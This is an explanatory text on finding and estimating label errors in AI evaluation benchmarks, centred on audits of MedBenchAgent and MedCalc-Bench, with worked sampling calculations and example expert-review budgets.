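Errors in generated questions can share a cause. In *MedBenchAgent*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a pipeline that made 16,248 questions about mammograms and breast ultrasound images. They checked a random sample of 1,000 to see whether each question matched the intended task, had one clear answer that followed from the source annotation, and was free of other defects such as leaked answers or unsupported details. Six failed. Four of these came from one template fault, in which the question asked how suspicious a finding was on a standard scale but the answer options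 listed types of finding. The other two contained details that the annotations did not support.

The 95% interval for the failure rate is about 0.3% to 1.3%, or roughly 45 to 210 items in the full set. About 65 of them probably have the template fault, and a programmer could find these with a text search and correct them by changing one template. The other fault would take more work because there is no single phrase to search for. So a reviewer who finds an error should ask what caused it before moving on.

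The low failure rate doesn't apply to sets made from papers. A program derived MedBenchAgent's answers from annotations supplied with existing image collections, so the pipeline did not have to match captions, interpret authors' claims or have a model read the images. The reviewers also checked each item against its annotation, not the scan, so they would have missed any mistake in the annotation. The reference answers matched the annotations even in the six items that failed.

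Fu and colleagues also used the pipeline on images of skin lesions, and all 200 items they checked passed. This puts the failure rate below about 1.5%, but it does not show that the skin questions are better than the breast questions. At a failure rate of 0.6%, a sample of 200 would contain no failures 30% of the time.

### A staged audit of medical calculations

When experts can't check everything, a builder can have models search the whole set for suspicious items and send those to people. The best-documented example is an audit of MedCalc-Bench, a text benchmark for medical calculations by Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024). Each item has a patient note and a question such as "What is the patient's creatinine clearance?" The 1,047 test items cover 55 calculators, with at most 20 items per calculator.

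Khandekar and colleagues took notes from papers in PubMed Central, exam questions and synthetic cases written for earlier tests, although Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), who did the audit, describe them all as real cases from PubMed Central papers in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*. For 21 calculators, Khandekar and colleagues found no suitable notes, so they filled in templates for 10 and had clinicians write notes for the other 11. At 20 notes per calculator, these 21 account for about 420 items, or 40% of the test.

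GPT-4 extracted the values from the notes, medical professionals checked and corrected them, and scripts calculated the labels. Ye and colleagues still found many errors. In one item, the pipeline seems to have confused albumin with haemoglobin. The script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score for a patient's level of consciousness, counted one value twice. Another item required a correction that applies to high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was low. A faulty script can affect every item it labels, and checking the extracted values would not expose it.

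The audit had three stages. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro received each item with its label, the extracted values and an explanation of the calculation, and searched the web for the correct formula. The researchers ran this check five times per item and flagged a label if Gemini judged it wrong in at least four runs.

In the second stage, the same model calculated the answer from the note and the question alone, again five times, with web search and a tool for running code. It could also answer that the note lacked the necessary information. The researchers accepted a new label if at least four runs agreed, or if three agreed and another came close. They counted a conflict if the old and new labels differed by more than 5% or the new label was "unknown".

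In the third stage, 50 of the conflicts each went to one of three physicians, who calculated the answer without seeing the label.

| Stage | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model checks the old labels | 1,047 | 279 flagged (26.6%) |
| Model calculates new labels | 1,047 | 887 new labels, of which 286 conflict with the old ones; no consensus on 160 |
| Physicians calculate the answer | 50 of the 286 conflicts | New label matches in 37 (74%), old label in 10 (20%) |

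Forty of the 50 old labels were wrong by the physicians' standard, which supports the flags. Thirteen of the 50 new labels also did not match the physician's answer, so a builder shouldn't simply replace old labels with a model's answers.

Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27.3% of the original labels are probably wrong (286 conflicts out of 1,047 labels). This treats every conflict as an error in the old label, but the physicians agreed with the old label in a fifth of the cases they checked. If 80% of the 286 old labels are wrong, that makes about 229 errors, or 22% of the test. Even that may be too high, because the 50 checked cases came from a list ranked by the size of the disagreement. For many scores, the physicians' standard accepted a label that was one point off, while the rule for finding conflicts did not. Labels of 3 and 4 would therefore count as a conflict, but a physician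 who calculated 4 could match both.

The first two stages used the same model, so their similar totals are weak confirmation. If Gemini processes a formula incorrectly, the same error may appear in all ten runs.

Four leading models of February 2026 scored 62.5% to 69.4% on the 887 items with the old labels, and 16 to 23 points higher with the corrected ones. Some of that gain may come from models repeating Gemini's mistakes, since physicians had checked only a small part of the corrected labels.

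Ye and colleagues also tested whether the labels matter for training. They used reinforcement learning to train two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 items, rewarding one copy for matching the old labels and the other for matching the new ones. Both started at 28% on the 50 items that the physicians had answered. Late in training, the copy trained on the old labels averaged 38.4% and the copy trained on the new labels averaged 51.9%.

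The 13.5-point difference is about seven of the 50 questions, and the researchers had picked those 50 because the two sets of labels disagreed on them. On all 887 items, scored with the new labels, the difference was 8.7 points, and on three related medical tests it was only about 1 point. The corrected labels did produce a better model, but 13.5 points is an estimate for the most disputed items.

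Corrections help only if people use them. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) uses a corrected release of MedCalc-Bench as its main test, citing the audits as the reason. But when Ye and colleagues tried to reproduce scores that Anthropic published in January 2026, their results suggested that the company had used the original labels.

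### The items that nobody flagged

The physicians checked none of the other 761 MedCalc-Bench items. For 601 of these, the old and new labels agree, and for 160 the model never settled on an answer. If all 761 labels were right, the error rate for the whole test would be about 22%. If 5% of the 601 and half of the 160 were wrong, it would be 32%. Checking a small random sample from each group would have narrowed this range considerably.

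For example, in an invented set of 10,000 figure questions, a model flags 1,000, and experts check 200 of the flagged questions and 200 of the unflagged ones.

| Group | Items | Wrong in a sample of 200 | Estimated wrong items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 120 (60%) | 600 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 8 (4%) | 360 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 960 |

The estimated error rate is 9.6%. Counting only the errors among flagged items would give 6%. Pooling the two samples would give 32% (128 errors in 400 items), which is far too high because half of the checks went to flagged items, although they make up only a tenth of the set.

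An audit of CyberGym, a benchmark of software security tasks, had to make the same adjustment. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes a second review of 90 of the audit's 1,400 agreed labels, with extra checks in the groups where the audit had found problems. Two of the 90 labels were wrong, or 2.2%. Both were in a group of 149 tasks from which the reviewers had drawn 25, so the weighted estimate is

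(149 / 1,400) × (2 / 25) = 0.85%

According to the paper, this is not an upper limit, because groups with no observed errors may still contain some. The reviewers found no errors in the 40 tasks they checked from the group where the audit had found no problem, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%.

Even a good model can miss many labeling errors. On a random sample of ImageNet photographs, the two models that Guo used as checkers caught only 47% of the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, they caught one of the 14 wrong labels that a volunteer had found. They did much better on images that other models had failed, so their success on one kind of image did not predict their success on another.

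Simple rules can supplement the models' flags. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that extracts crystal measurements from papers. Its checks stopped 402 of 816 candidate values, but of 112 values it accepted from three papers, 30 were still defective. Rules that need no reference data, mainly about which values a crystal's symmetry allows, caught 21 of those 30. A pipeline that reads figures could likewise reject a time beyond the end of the axis or a share above 100%. Such rules would not catch a plateau recorded as 28 hours instead of 20, because both values are within the axis range.

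How experts should divide their time depends on the purpose. To repair the set, they should start with the flagged items. In the invented set, checking and correcting all 1,000 flagged items would cut the error rate from 9.6% to 3.6%, while doing the same for 1,000 random items would cut it only to about 8.6%.

For estimation, most of the checks should go to the unflagged items. The margin is smallest when each group's share of the checks is proportional to

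number of items × √(e × (1 − e))

where e is the group's error rate. For the invented set, this means about 87 flagged and 313 unflagged items instead of 200 of each, and it reduces the margin from about 2.5 points to 2.2.

The error rates aren't known in advance, so Lin and colleagues update their predictions as reviews come in. They also divide some of the reviews among all groups in proportion to size, so that a wrong prediction cannot exclude a group. On 33,403 species labels from wildlife monitoring in Kenya, the method needed a median of 603 reviews, compared with 814 for random selection. On a set of labelled names in text, it reduced the number only from 293 to 281. The method helps most when error rates differ widely between groups. A builder who uses it has to record each item's selection probability, because the final estimate uses these probabilities to weight the items.

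### A review budget for 10,000 items

The following budget is an example for an invented set of 10,000 figure questions, not an established standard. If experts answer without seeing the label and take ten minutes per question, checking every item once would take about 1,670 hours.

| Use of the set | Items to check | Expert answers | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking progress over time | 400 random items from different papers, 100 of them by a second expert | 500 | 83 |
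| Ranking two close competitors | The 1,700 items on which the two models gave different answers, and about 300 of them by a second expert | 2,000 | 333 |
| Supporting a high-stakes claim | 1,000 random items by two specialists, about 350 by a third, and 300 by an outside specialist | 2,650 | 442 |

A builder who wants to track progress mainly needs a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong. If experts check 400 items and the error rate is near 10%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell whether a model scoring 88% still has room to improve. The 100 items checked by more than one expert show how often the experts disagree.

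The overall error rate is much less useful for a close ranking, because wrong labels can favour one model. Suppose that model A leads model B by 2 points, or 200 items, on a set of 10,000, and that the models choose different options on 1,700 items. Experts need to check only those 1,700, because when both models choose the same option, correcting the label changes both scores equally. A second expert answers the items on which the first contradicted the label, so that one person's mistake does not decide the order. The builder then corrects the labels and recalculates the scores.

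Even if experts check every label, a small lead could still be due to the choice of questions. If exactly one of the two models matched the label on 1,500 of the items, that choice alone could shift the gap by about 0.8 points either way, or about 1 point if items from the same paper are correlated as in the earlier example. The method is also less efficient for a long list of models, because some pair of them will differ on almost every item. A builder could apply it to only the top two or three.

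For a high-stakes claim, such as that a model reads medical scans correctly 95% of the time, it is better to report the score on 1,000 thoroughly checked items than on 10,000 doubtful ones. With 1,000 items, the sampling margin at 95% is only about 1.4 points, and a label error rate of several percent could shift the score by more than that. To check the items thoroughly, two specialists answer every item, and a third decides when they disagree. The third specialist would decide about 350 items if disagreements are as common as on the medical claims in M2-Verify, where two experts gave different answers to about a third of the items.

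An outside specialist then checks 300 of the 1,000 finished items. If none contains an error, the error rate in the finished subset is probably below 1%. If any do, the builder has to find the causes, correct the subset and draw a new random sample, because the 300 checked items are no longer typical of the rest once their errors have been corrected.

Under all three budgets, the builder should start with a pilot in which experts check about 100 random items. If they find faults in 37 of them, as in ArXivQA, the builder should repair the pipeline before paying for hundreds of hours of review.
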